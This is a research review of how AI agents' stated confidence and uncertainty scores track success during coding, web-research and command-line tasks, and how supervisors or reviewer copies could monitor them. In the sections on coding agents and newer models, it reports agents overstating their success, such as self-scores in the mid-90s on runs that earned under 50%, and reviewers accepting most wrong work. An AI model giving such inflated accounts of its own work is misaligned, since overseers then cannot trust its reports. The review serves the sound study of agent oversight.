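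U = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² ).

N is the number of steps. Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step *i*, computed from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The weight Wᵢ reflects how far the agent seems to have strayed, based on how far its work has moved from the question and how poorly each observation fits the action before it. A statistical model trained on hand-labelled examples uses these distances to infer which of three hidden states the agent is in: on track, moderately off track or badly off track.

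The SAUP paper tested the method on question-answering tasks, measuring how well its scores separated right from wrong answers. With GPT-4o on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps, SAUP's AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the best method that used a single step and 0.72 for the same root mean square without the weights. On HotpotQA the gain over the best single-step method was tiny, 0.778 against 0.772.

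SAUP has no term for recovery. Every squared term is zero or positive, so a later repair can't cancel an earlier step's uncertainty, and extra steps can only dilute it. If one step has an uncertainty of 2, the others have 0.5, and all weights equal 1, the score is 0.79 after 10 steps and 0.54 after 100, whether the agent fixed the problem or built on it. The weights could reduce this problem if the hidden state returns to "on track" after a repair, but that depends on whether the two distances reflect the repair.

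Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from information theory. For a task *x* and the decisions y₁, y₂ and so on, they split the uncertainty of decision *t* into two parts:

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁…y_{t−1}, x) + Σ_{i<t} I(y_t ; yᵢ | y_{i+1}…y_{t−1}, x).

The first part, an *entropy*, measures how widely the agent's possible decisions vary at this point, given what it has already done. The second part adds up *mutual information*, which measures how much an earlier decision affects this one, and the authors treat it as inherited uncertainty. They estimate both by sampling ten runs of the task, with ten alternative decisions at each step. The score for the attempt averages over the runs:

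U = (1/Z) × Σ_z (1/λ_z) × Σ_t (entropy at step *t* + estimated inherited uncertainty at step *t*).

Z is the number of sampled runs, and λ_z is a correction that keeps longer runs from scoring higher just because they have more steps. On operating-system tasks, where five models succeeded 34% of the time on average, UProp's average AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best competing score. Removing the inherited part lowered each model's AUROC by 4 to 7 points.

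UProp assumes that the agent's decisions completely determine what it observes, so its formula has no term for a timeout that happens in one run in ten regardless of what the agent does. It also counts a repair as inherited uncertainty, because a repair depends on the earlier mistake just as a further error built on that mistake would. And if the agent makes the same wrong choice in every sample, the choice adds no uncertainty.

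Both papers compare their method with other uncertainty scores but not with the number of steps alone, a baseline that Lin and colleagues recommend because longer attempts fail more often. Neither method's score can be read directly as a probability. To turn a SAUP score of 0.79 into a chance of success, a supervisor would need a record of how past attempts with similar scores ended, kept separately for each checkpoint.

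## Coding agents asked for their odds of success as they work

Two research groups have asked coding agents how confident they were of success while fixing bugs. In the earlier study, the average confidence of Claude Sonnet models rose as they worked, but in the later one it fell for all three models, including a newer Claude model. Both groups used tasks from versions of SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project's code, and it succeeds if its repaired code passes tests that it cannot see.

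### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave agents 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and allowed 70 tool calls per task, which was rarely too few. They compared five OpenAI models with five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 twice, once with reasoning off and once at medium effort. After every tool call, they told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the fault with the calls that remained. After submitting its repair, the agent estimated the chance that the repair was correct.

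To encourage honest estimates, the researchers told the agent in its instructions that some tasks might be impossible for it, and that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates rather than its success at the repairs.

Agents finish after different numbers of calls. If one submitted its repair after 20 calls, the researchers also used its 20th estimate for steps 21 to 70, so the average at every step covers the same attempts. As the last section explained, an average that drifts predictably over a fixed set of attempts must be wrong at some step. The models' averages were too high throughout, and only GPT-4o's came down much.

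| Models | Overconfidence as the work went on | AUROC as the work went on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fell substantially | Rose |
| GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 with reasoning off | No substantial fall | Rose |
| GPT-5.1 at medium effort | No substantial fall | No steady rise |
| Claude Sonnet models | Rose | Rose early, then fell below its starting value |

For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, estimates made after submission ranked attempts significantly better than those made after the first tool call. The other six models showed no such gain.

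The Sonnet models' AUROC rose and fell because their confidence grew at different speeds on different tasks. It climbed quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, which separated successes from failures. On tasks that they went on to fail, it climbed slowly, but it kept climbing. Estimates can't go above 100%, so the failures eventually caught up. Six invented attempts show the effect:

| Attempt | Outcome | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 40 |
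|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | success | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | success | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| 4 | failure | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| 5 | failure | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 6 | failure | 45% | 50% | 86% |
| Average | 50% succeed | 57.5% | 70% | 89% |
| AUROC | | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

A supervisor could sort these attempts fairly well at step 10 but hardly at all at step 40, even though the agent has seen far more evidence by then. This loss was partly reversible in the real experiment, where several Sonnet models ranked their attempts significantly better when the researchers asked them after submission whether the finished repair was correct.

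One possible reason for the slow climb in confidence on failing tasks is that agents write tests for their own code and treat a pass as a sign that the code works. *FeatureArc* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents add features to a program in stages, compared agents' own tests with hidden ones. In comparable groups of attempts, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had passed, and 47.9% of the time when it had failed. A pass should therefore raise an agent's confidence by only a few points. It was even weaker evidence right after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of the 713 stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. An agent that has misunderstood the task will tend to write a test with the same misunderstanding. *FeatureArc* did not ask agents for probabilities, so the link to the Sonnet models' confidence is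 a guess.

Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act, to do better because their training might reward noticing a mistake and changing course. The four they tested (o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with 4,096 tokens of reasoning) did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC. GPT-5.1 is the most direct comparison because it ran with reasoning on and off, and its ranking improved significantly only with reasoning off.

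General ability didn't help either. GPT-4o, the weakest model at the repairs, was the only one to become much less overconfident. In a separate experiment on 1,140 short Python exercises, the researchers asked models to estimate their odds of success before writing any code. Every model was overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less so, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. Yet Claude was also the family whose estimates got worse during long tasks.

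### Nine offers at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues also tested what happens when a model learns for certain that it has failed, which an agent rarely does in the middle of a repair. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python exercise. The model stated its chance of solving the exercise and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, learned whether the code was correct, and won or lost one dollar. The model could still see all earlier offers, answers and results.

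The researchers set the chance of success at 50%. They used 271 exercises that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed to build 512 (2⁹) sequences of nine offers, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable exercises. For the later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced exercises that did not fit these groups. A model that accepts every offer earns nothing on average, as does one that declines every offer. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would accept half of the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

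No model learned to state sound odds. After eight offers, half of which they could not have solved, all of them still gave an average chance of success above 50%. They differed in how much their estimates and their choices moved:

- GPT-4.1 changed neither. Its stated odds and its acceptance rate stayed almost where they began, and its profit stayed near zero.
- Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated odds somewhat and its acceptance rate a great deal. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half, and its profits rose.
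- The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became less overconfident and earned much more, mostly by declining more offers.
- Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, although it was more capable in general.

In many of the large models, as in Sonnet 3.5, acceptances fell sharply and stated odds fell much less. Because the odds did fall, the experiment gives little evidence that models learned to decline without changing their stated odds.

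Decision theory explains how a small change in odds can produce a large change in choices. If *u*(*w*) is the value a model places on total winnings of *w* dollars, it should be indifferent to an offer when

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

A model that values every dollar equally has a threshold *p* of 50%. If losing a dollar counts three times as much as winning one, the threshold is 75%. Suppose a model with the 75% threshold rates most offers at 80%, and a few failures bring its estimates down to 72%. That 8-point drop switches it from accepting most offers to declining most of them. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was averse to risk. They worked out a threshold for each model at each level of winnings, and those thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of its decisions.

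A model can raise its profits by being more cautious, without getting better at telling which exercises are hard. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable offers and 81% of the unsolvable ones earns (0.95 − 0.81)/2, or 7 cents per offer. With the same ability to rank offers but a stricter threshold, it might accept 65% of the solvable offers and 35% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 15 cents. This is roughly what happened to Sonnet 3.5, whose AUROC did not improve over the nine offers. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones.

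The experiment gave the models a lot of help. The researchers instructed them to treat an accepted contract that ended in failure as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful afterwards. An agent repairing software gets no such hint, and a failed test is weaker evidence than a clear verdict. But the researchers had also turned reasoning off, since a model that could reason in private might solve the exercise before giving its odds. Models with reasoning might learn more from the same failures.

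Nine offers are also a short record. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from the outcomes of a large bank of past attempts. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, its estimates had an average AUROC of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for the models' stated confidence. The estimates ranked attempts better as the bank grew. The paper made them only after the agent had finished, so it did not test whether a record of past attempts would help partway through.

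### A separate copy that reads the record

Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates both during the work and in the reviews of finished patches described earlier. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a repair changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps in each run, they gave the record so far to a separate copy of the same model, which could read and search the project's files but not run or change anything. The copy considered whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion, then estimated the chance of success.

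The averages below include the estimates from before the work began and from the ordinary review of the finished patch:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the run | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the run | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the run | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |

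All three models became less confident between the first checkpoint and the last. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 31 points above the base rate to 10 points below it. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet".

As GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell towards the base rate, its calibration error dropped from 0.32 to 0.19. But its AUROC was 0.53 at both 25% and 75% of the run, so it got no better at telling successes from failures. Its average confidence on successes stayed within 5 points of its average confidence on failures throughout the run. Opus 4.5 lost more confidence on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points), and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Stopping every Opus attempt with an estimate below 50% at the halfway point would have ended many attempts that were going to succeed.

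Gemini 3 Pro did better on ranking, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, although the size of its drop in confidence had no significant link with the outcome. The AUROC gain could easily be noise, because only 22 of its 100 attempts succeeded and the paper's confidence intervals for AUROC span about 0.25.

The recovery in the last row of the table came from a reviewer who saw the finished patch in place but not the steps that led to it. A tidy patch can look convincing. For a task involving a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the model gave a 45% chance of success before starting and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. The reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic "seems sound" and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

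Kaddour and colleagues tried to counter this effect with a prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating. For a repair to the OpenLibrary catalogue that later failed, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer estimated 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. Overall, the prompt cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by similar amounts on failures (12 points) and successes (11 points). Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, which is more useful, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers used this prompt only on finished patches.

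### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the estimate | The agent doing the work | A separate copy reading the record |
| Models | Five OpenAI and five Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Question | Chance of success with the remaining tool calls | Chance of success, after checking for signs of trouble |
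| Timing | After every tool call and after submission | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, with larger repairs |

No model appears in both studies, and neither group asked the acting agent and a separate copy the same question at the same point in a run. The two sets of averages therefore can't isolate a cause, but comparisons within each study still count against some of the simpler explanations.

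On the same tasks with the same prompts, GPT-4o became less confident and the Sonnet models became more confident, so the direction of change depends partly on the model. A trait shared by all Claude models cannot explain the conflicting results, because the Sonnet models' confidence rose while Opus 4.5's fell most steeply. A general change between model generations is also an unlikely explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both came out in autumn 2025.

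Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the change in confidence, because the Sonnet models gained confidence even on repairs they failed, and Opus 4.5 lost it even on repairs it completed. If agents became more doubtful as they ran into trouble on harder repairs, their confidence on successes and failures should have diverged within each study. Larger repairs could still lower confidence by producing longer, messier records that look bad whether or not the attempt succeeds.

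A separate copy isn't always more pessimistic than the agent doing the work. The copies that reviewed finished patches gave average estimates of 61% to 77%, far above the base rates. The models also didn't reliably favour their own work. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. These comparisons all used finished patches, so they don't show whether an agent partway through its own work is more hopeful than an outside reader would be.

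The wording of the question probably explains part of the fall. Kaddour and colleagues used the same prompt at every checkpoint, so the wording could lower estimates over time only because the record grew. A longer record contains more dead ends and failed commands, and a reader looking for signs of confusion will find more of them. The acting agent in the earlier study was asked what it could still do with its remaining calls, which directs attention to the repair rather than the mistakes. The bug-finding prompt shifted average estimates by 5 to 18 points, a large effect but less than half of Opus 4.5's fall.

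Timing also makes the conflict look larger than it is. The later study's last checkpoint came when a quarter of the steps remained, and the repair may often have been incomplete. In the earlier study, the averages at late steps include many final estimates from agents that had already submitted. Estimates for finished work were high in both studies, so part of the difference comes from comparing estimates made during the work with estimates made after it. Timing can't explain all of the difference, because the Sonnet models were already gaining confidence in their early steps.

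The best-supported explanation is that a reader who sees an unfinished repair and looks for problems gives lower odds of success as the record grows, while an agent still working on a repair gives higher odds. Testing this would require a single set of runs in which the acting agent and a separate copy of it answer the same question at the same steps.

Neither pattern is universal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that when agents answered research questions, their confidence at the final step was 15 points above its earlier average on correct runs and 6 points below it on incorrect ones. Midpoint estimates also predicted the outcome better on some command-line tasks, as the next section explains.

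### Tests with newer models

Neither group appears to have repeated its experiment with models released since spring 2026. Newer studies mostly collect estimates before or after the work, and they still find large errors at both points.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they started, to estimate their odds of success on two sets of terminal tasks from the task description alone. All were overconfident. GLM-5.2 was the least so, with average estimates 13 points above its success rate on the easier set and 15 points above on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was 38 and 41 points too high. Every model lowered its estimates on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell.

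*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their finished work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Hidden tests determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and their self-assigned scores had little relation to the true ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that earned less than 50%.

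Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This may be weak evidence about its self-knowledge, because Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on these tasks, and a model that always guessed about 86% would also be too low almost every time. When a rebuild of the PHP language went badly, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored themselves at around 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

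A November study lets us compare a wider range of current models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models judge whether coding work was right or wrong. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of two shares, the correct work that the reviewer accepts and the wrong work that it rejects. That puts the verdicts on the same scale as the probabilities above:

| Reviewer | Wrong work it accepted | Correct work it rejected | AUROC from these shares |
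|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.51 |

The Claude models and Kimi K3 accepted nearly everything, while the two newest OpenAI models rejected more than half of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra let through far fewer mistakes than Opus 5.5, but only because it rejected so much work overall. Its verdicts were barely better than guessing. Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviewers, which used models from late 2025, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, so these newer reviewers look no better at telling good work from bad. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a yes-or-no verdict discards information that a probability would keep.

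An agent's stated confidence was an equally weak predictor of success in a September test on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Barkan and colleagues had used. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for the agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B.

Better estimates during the work would still be valuable, because the strongest agents often go wrong early. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on multi-step software tasks. The share of attempts still on track fell from 34.9% at the start to 9.0% at the end. A sound running estimate would have to be low from the beginning on most of these attempts.

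A good AUROC may overstate how much an agent notices about its own progress. In both main studies, each model tried each task once, so a model could score well just by recognising which tasks were hard. Separating the two abilities requires several attempts at the same task, some successful and some not. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) made that comparison with 147,002 records of coding attempts, using trained predictors instead of the agents' own estimates. The early steps of an attempt told the predictors very little beyond what was in the task description. When the predictors had to pick out the successful attempts at the same task, their AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance.

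## Research agents: how early confidence predicts failure

An agent that answers a hard question by searching the web can drop one line of search and start another without undoing anything, whereas the coding agents in the last section had already changed files by the time they turned to another approach. In *Last Step Matters*, researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group recorded research agents' confidence at every step to find out how early it distinguishes attempts that will fail from those that will succeed.

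They tested five open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. They chose open models because they needed the token probabilities at every step. The questions came from three collections:

| Collection | Questions used | Kind of question | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 200 | Facts that are hard to find online | 31.6 |
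| BrowseComp-zh | 289 | The Chinese-language counterpart | 20.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 157 | Expert-level questions, text only | 13.5 |

The agent had one tool that returned the top ten Google results for a query and another that opened a page and summarised the useful parts. It could make up to 80 tool calls. Each model tried every question eight times, about 25,800 attempts in total, and a language model checked the final answers against the known ones. With every tool call, the agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed four scores from the token probabilities.

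### Cutting attempts at equal fractions of their length

Attempts vary in length, so the researchers cut each one at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its steps. At each cut, they computed the AUROC across attempts using only what the agent had produced so far, separately for each of the 15 pairs of model and question set, then averaged the results. They left out attempts with fewer than 11 steps, which are too short for eleven separate cuts.

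A supervisor could not make these cuts live, because nobody knows how long an attempt will be until it ends. The cuts can also leak information about the outcome. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published failure predictor for coding agents. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% cut, but 0.57 when they cut every attempt at a fixed step that showed the predictor a similar amount of work. The final length alone gave 0.61, so much of the difference came from length.

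For research agents, the leak could bias the ranking in either direction. Suppose failing attempts run longer, so their confidence is read at a later step. This makes the ranking look better than it is if confidence tends to fall with the step number, and worse if confidence tends to rise.

### Halfway through and at the end

Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. At the last step, the average AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85, with individual results ranging from 0.74 for GLM-4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-27B on BrowseComp.

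Taking the lowest score so far was the best way to summarise confidence over time, but it raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62. Three trained classifiers that combined stated confidence with the four token scores did no better than stated confidence alone at any cut. Kimi K2.6, the largest and most successful model, reached 0.67 at the halfway cut, while the other four were between 0.56 and 0.59.

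Average confidence at the halfway cut was 77%, but 31% of the attempts succeeded. The calibration error was 0.46, equal to the gap between confidence and success rate, so the scores were too high in practically every bin. By the last step, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still 34 points too high. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found the same combination of good ranking and inflated confidence in two earlier models on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right about 53% of the time when it reported 90 to 94% confidence, and accuracy was close to zero for scores below 70%.

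Suppose a supervisor flags every attempt with a score below 80%. Averaged over the 15 pairs, 62% of attempts failed (the 31% success rate above apparently counts every attempt equally), so 100 attempts would include 62 failures and 38 successes. At the halfway cut, this rule flags about 38 of the failures but also about 18 of the successes. At the last step, it flags about 29 failures and one or two successes. Raising the threshold to 90% at the halfway cut flags about 93 of the 100 attempts, too many to be a useful warning.

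The AUROC of 0.85 at the end does not hold for every kind of agent. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stated confidence after the work had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, and 0.70 to 0.83 on the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. Kaddour and colleagues found that their coding agents' estimates made before the work tended to rank outcomes better than ordinary reviews afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. Final confidence may be less predictive for coding agents because they cannot see the tests that will decide whether a repair is right, whereas a research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question.

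As with the coding agents, some of the 0.85 may come from recognising hard questions. On one large set of coding attempts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.95 from a score that used only each task's failure rate. The research agents' early scores could also have benefited from recognising hard questions, but their AUROC was 0.60 or less, so the agents' confidence halfway through was a poor guide even to which questions were hard.

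### Path switching

The researchers attribute the weak early figures to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent has to identify a school headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s (Francis L. Bartels).

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
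| 2 | Repeats the search in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switches to headmasters with a student who won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switches again, combining the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95% |

The early scores were for directions that the agent soon abandoned, so they are weak evidence of whether it would find Bartels. High early scores can be misleading too, when the agent is confident about a lead that turns out to be wrong.

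To count switches, the researchers searched the agents' writing for 24 phrase patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the method by hand on 200 BrowseComp attempts by GLM-4.7. Almost every switch it flagged was real, but it missed about a quarter of all switches. Even so, it found at least one in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, 70% on the Chinese version and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. The averages were 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches per attempt, respectively.

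They then lined up the attempts at their last detected switch and measured the rank correlation between confidence and correctness at the steps around it. The correlation is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when a higher score always goes with a correct answer, and they ignored its sign. In the five steps before the last switch, it stayed below 0.15 for every combination of model and question set. It then rose steadily, reaching between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after the switch.

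Hard questions could produce this pattern if they cause both more switching and worse estimates. Sorting GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of its eight attempts succeeded tests this. On the hardest questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it. On the easiest, it rose from 0.57 to 0.77, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the rise.

But I'd expect a similar rise from any agent that is close to finishing. The steps after the last switch come late in the attempt, when the agent has found a likely answer and is confirming it, or has run out of leads. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with attempts that had no switch, at the same distance from the end, which the researchers don't report. The results on Humanity's Last Exam also count against their account, because only 37% of attempts there contained a detected switch,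 yet early prediction was weak in all 15 pairs. They don't refute it, since the 37% may include short attempts that the AUROC figures leave out. Even if the account is right, a supervisor can't know which switch was the last until the attempt is over.

### What the agents were asked

The confidence score in the main experiment was not an estimate of success. The prompt asked how likely it was that the next action would "retrieve information relevant for the current reasoning step", and it told the agent to give a low score to vague or repetitive searches. On that reading, 55% at step 4 of the Bartels example is a sensible rating of a speculative query. The researchers also tried two other ways of getting a score:

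| Method | When the agent gives the score | What the score should estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool call (main experiment) | After choosing the action | Whether this action will find relevant information |
| Before the tool call | After reasoning, before the action | Whether the current path will lead to the correct answer |
| Separate request | After each step, from the record so far | Whether the same path will lead to the correct answer |

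An agent can be fairly sure that its next search will turn up something relevant and still have little idea whether it will find the answer. Part of the 46-point gap between 77% and 31% may therefore come from the difference between these two questions rather than from overconfidence about the task.

The timing may also raise the main score. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action has a reason to defend it rather than criticise it. The paper uses this idea to interpret inflated scores in other experiments, but it would also apply to a score that the agent writes after choosing its search.

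The other two questions are closer to running confidence, but both ask about the current path. Suppose an agent thinks that its path has a 30% chance of leading to the answer, and that if the path fails it will notice, switch and succeed half the time. Its chance of success is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%,

but the right answer to either question is 30%. Path switching weakens the link between such a score and the final outcome even when the agent's judgement is perfect.

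The question probably also changes at the last step, because the agent then gives an answer and makes no tool call. *Last Step Matters* does not print the wording used there, but it follows the agent set-up of *BrowseConf*, in which the prompt asks how sure the agent is that its answer is correct. If the wording was the same, the jump to 0.85 came when the agent had a finished answer to judge and was asked for the first time whether it was right.

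It is hard to say how much of the early weakness comes from the wording of the confidence question. On Qwen3.5-122B and the two BrowseComp collections, all three methods ranked runs weakly early on and improved sharply near the end. These results are shown only as curves, for one model, so a modest gain from better wording might not be visible. Still, the wording is unlikely to be the main cause, because token probabilities don't depend on it in the same way and were no better than stated confidence at the halfway cut. A simple experiment that is still missing would ask the agent at every step how likely it is to give the correct answer in the end, by whatever route.

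### Warning signs that the scores missed

The records of the agents' attempts contained more information than their confidence scores did. In a small experiment, GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp attempts and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC was 0.62 after a tenth of the attempt and 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence at both points. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence did better, with 0.93 against 0.81. Hard questions also lead to repeated failed searches, so GLM-5.1 may have been rating the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the attempt.

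Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, found much the same with agents that carry out tasks on websites, using five models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.69. A simple statistical model that used counts of visible behaviour, such as repeated actions, loops and errors, had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.85 and beat stated confidence in all ten combinations of model and test. But this was easier than predicting a future failure, because the scores were used to detect whether an attempt had already made its first serious uncorrected error, which a language model had marked in each failed attempt.

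The strongest evidence for early prediction comes from models' internal activations. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) and could predict failure from the first round of a crafting game and a shopping simulation. In that round, scores based on visible behaviour were barely better than guessing.

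This may be another case of recognising hard tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied similar classifiers to two larger models that had tried each coding task ten times, the average AUROC within a single task was 0.51, close to chance. The activations did contain a lot of information about the length of the record so far and which software project the agent was working on.

### Work that can be undone and work that cannot

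The same confidence scores did better on command-line work. The researchers ran three of their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands:

| Model | Kind of task | 20% of the way | Halfway | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| | Command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
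| | Command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| | Command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Their explanation is that an early judgement stays relevant when the agent runs commands, because a command can create or change files and every later step has to start from the result. A search changes only the agent's record. Consistent with this, they detected a switch in only half of the Terminal-Bench attempts, with an average of 2.1 per attempt.

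*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what an agent knows, which a developer can always roll back by cutting the record short, and what it has changed in the world, which may be impossible to restore. In both cases, the time and computing already spent are gone. A research agent that wastes 60 of its 80 tool calls can't recover them, but this loss is much smaller than that of a deleted database. Starting again therefore suits research tasks, and in the same study it worked better than reflecting midway.

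*SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that mistakes do more harm when they change something. It studied agents on simulated airline and shop customer service tasks. In the most affected models, each additional deviation in an action that changed the environment was associated with a drop in the odds of success of 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the shop tasks. A 92% drop in the odds takes an attempt from a 70% chance of success to about 16%. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect. The test grades attempts largely by the final state of a database, so a wrong change hurts the result almost by definition.

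It is less clear whether commitment explains the better early predictions. The AUROCs on Terminal-Bench were already 0.66 to 0.76 a fifth of the way through and rose by at most 0.06 by the 70% cut. If they depended on the agent's accumulated changes, they should have risen more as the agent made more changes.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench attempts by seven models from 2025. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, in attempts with a median length of 27 steps. The point after which the annotators saw no recovery came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure at about step 16. A fifth of the way through, most agents would have had no error message to react to, so a useful estimate at that point probably reflects how hard the task looks. The prompt may also matter, but *Last Step Matters* does not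 print the question it used on Terminal-Bench.

The failed attempts also suggest that agents often become committed to a course of action by what they believe rather than by what they have changed. In one attempt, a command that should have moved the agent into its project folder silently did nothing. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and found out at step 23, when a command to save the work failed. Copying the pages to the right folder would probably have fixed this. Before step 23, the agent had no reason to doubt where it was, so its confidence could not have warned anyone.

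Agents can often repair mistakes on the command line, since 71% of successful attempts recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed attempts encountered visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). However, 92% of successful attempts responded to at least one signal before the point of no recovery, compared with 37% of failed ones.

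## Injected tool faults: errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

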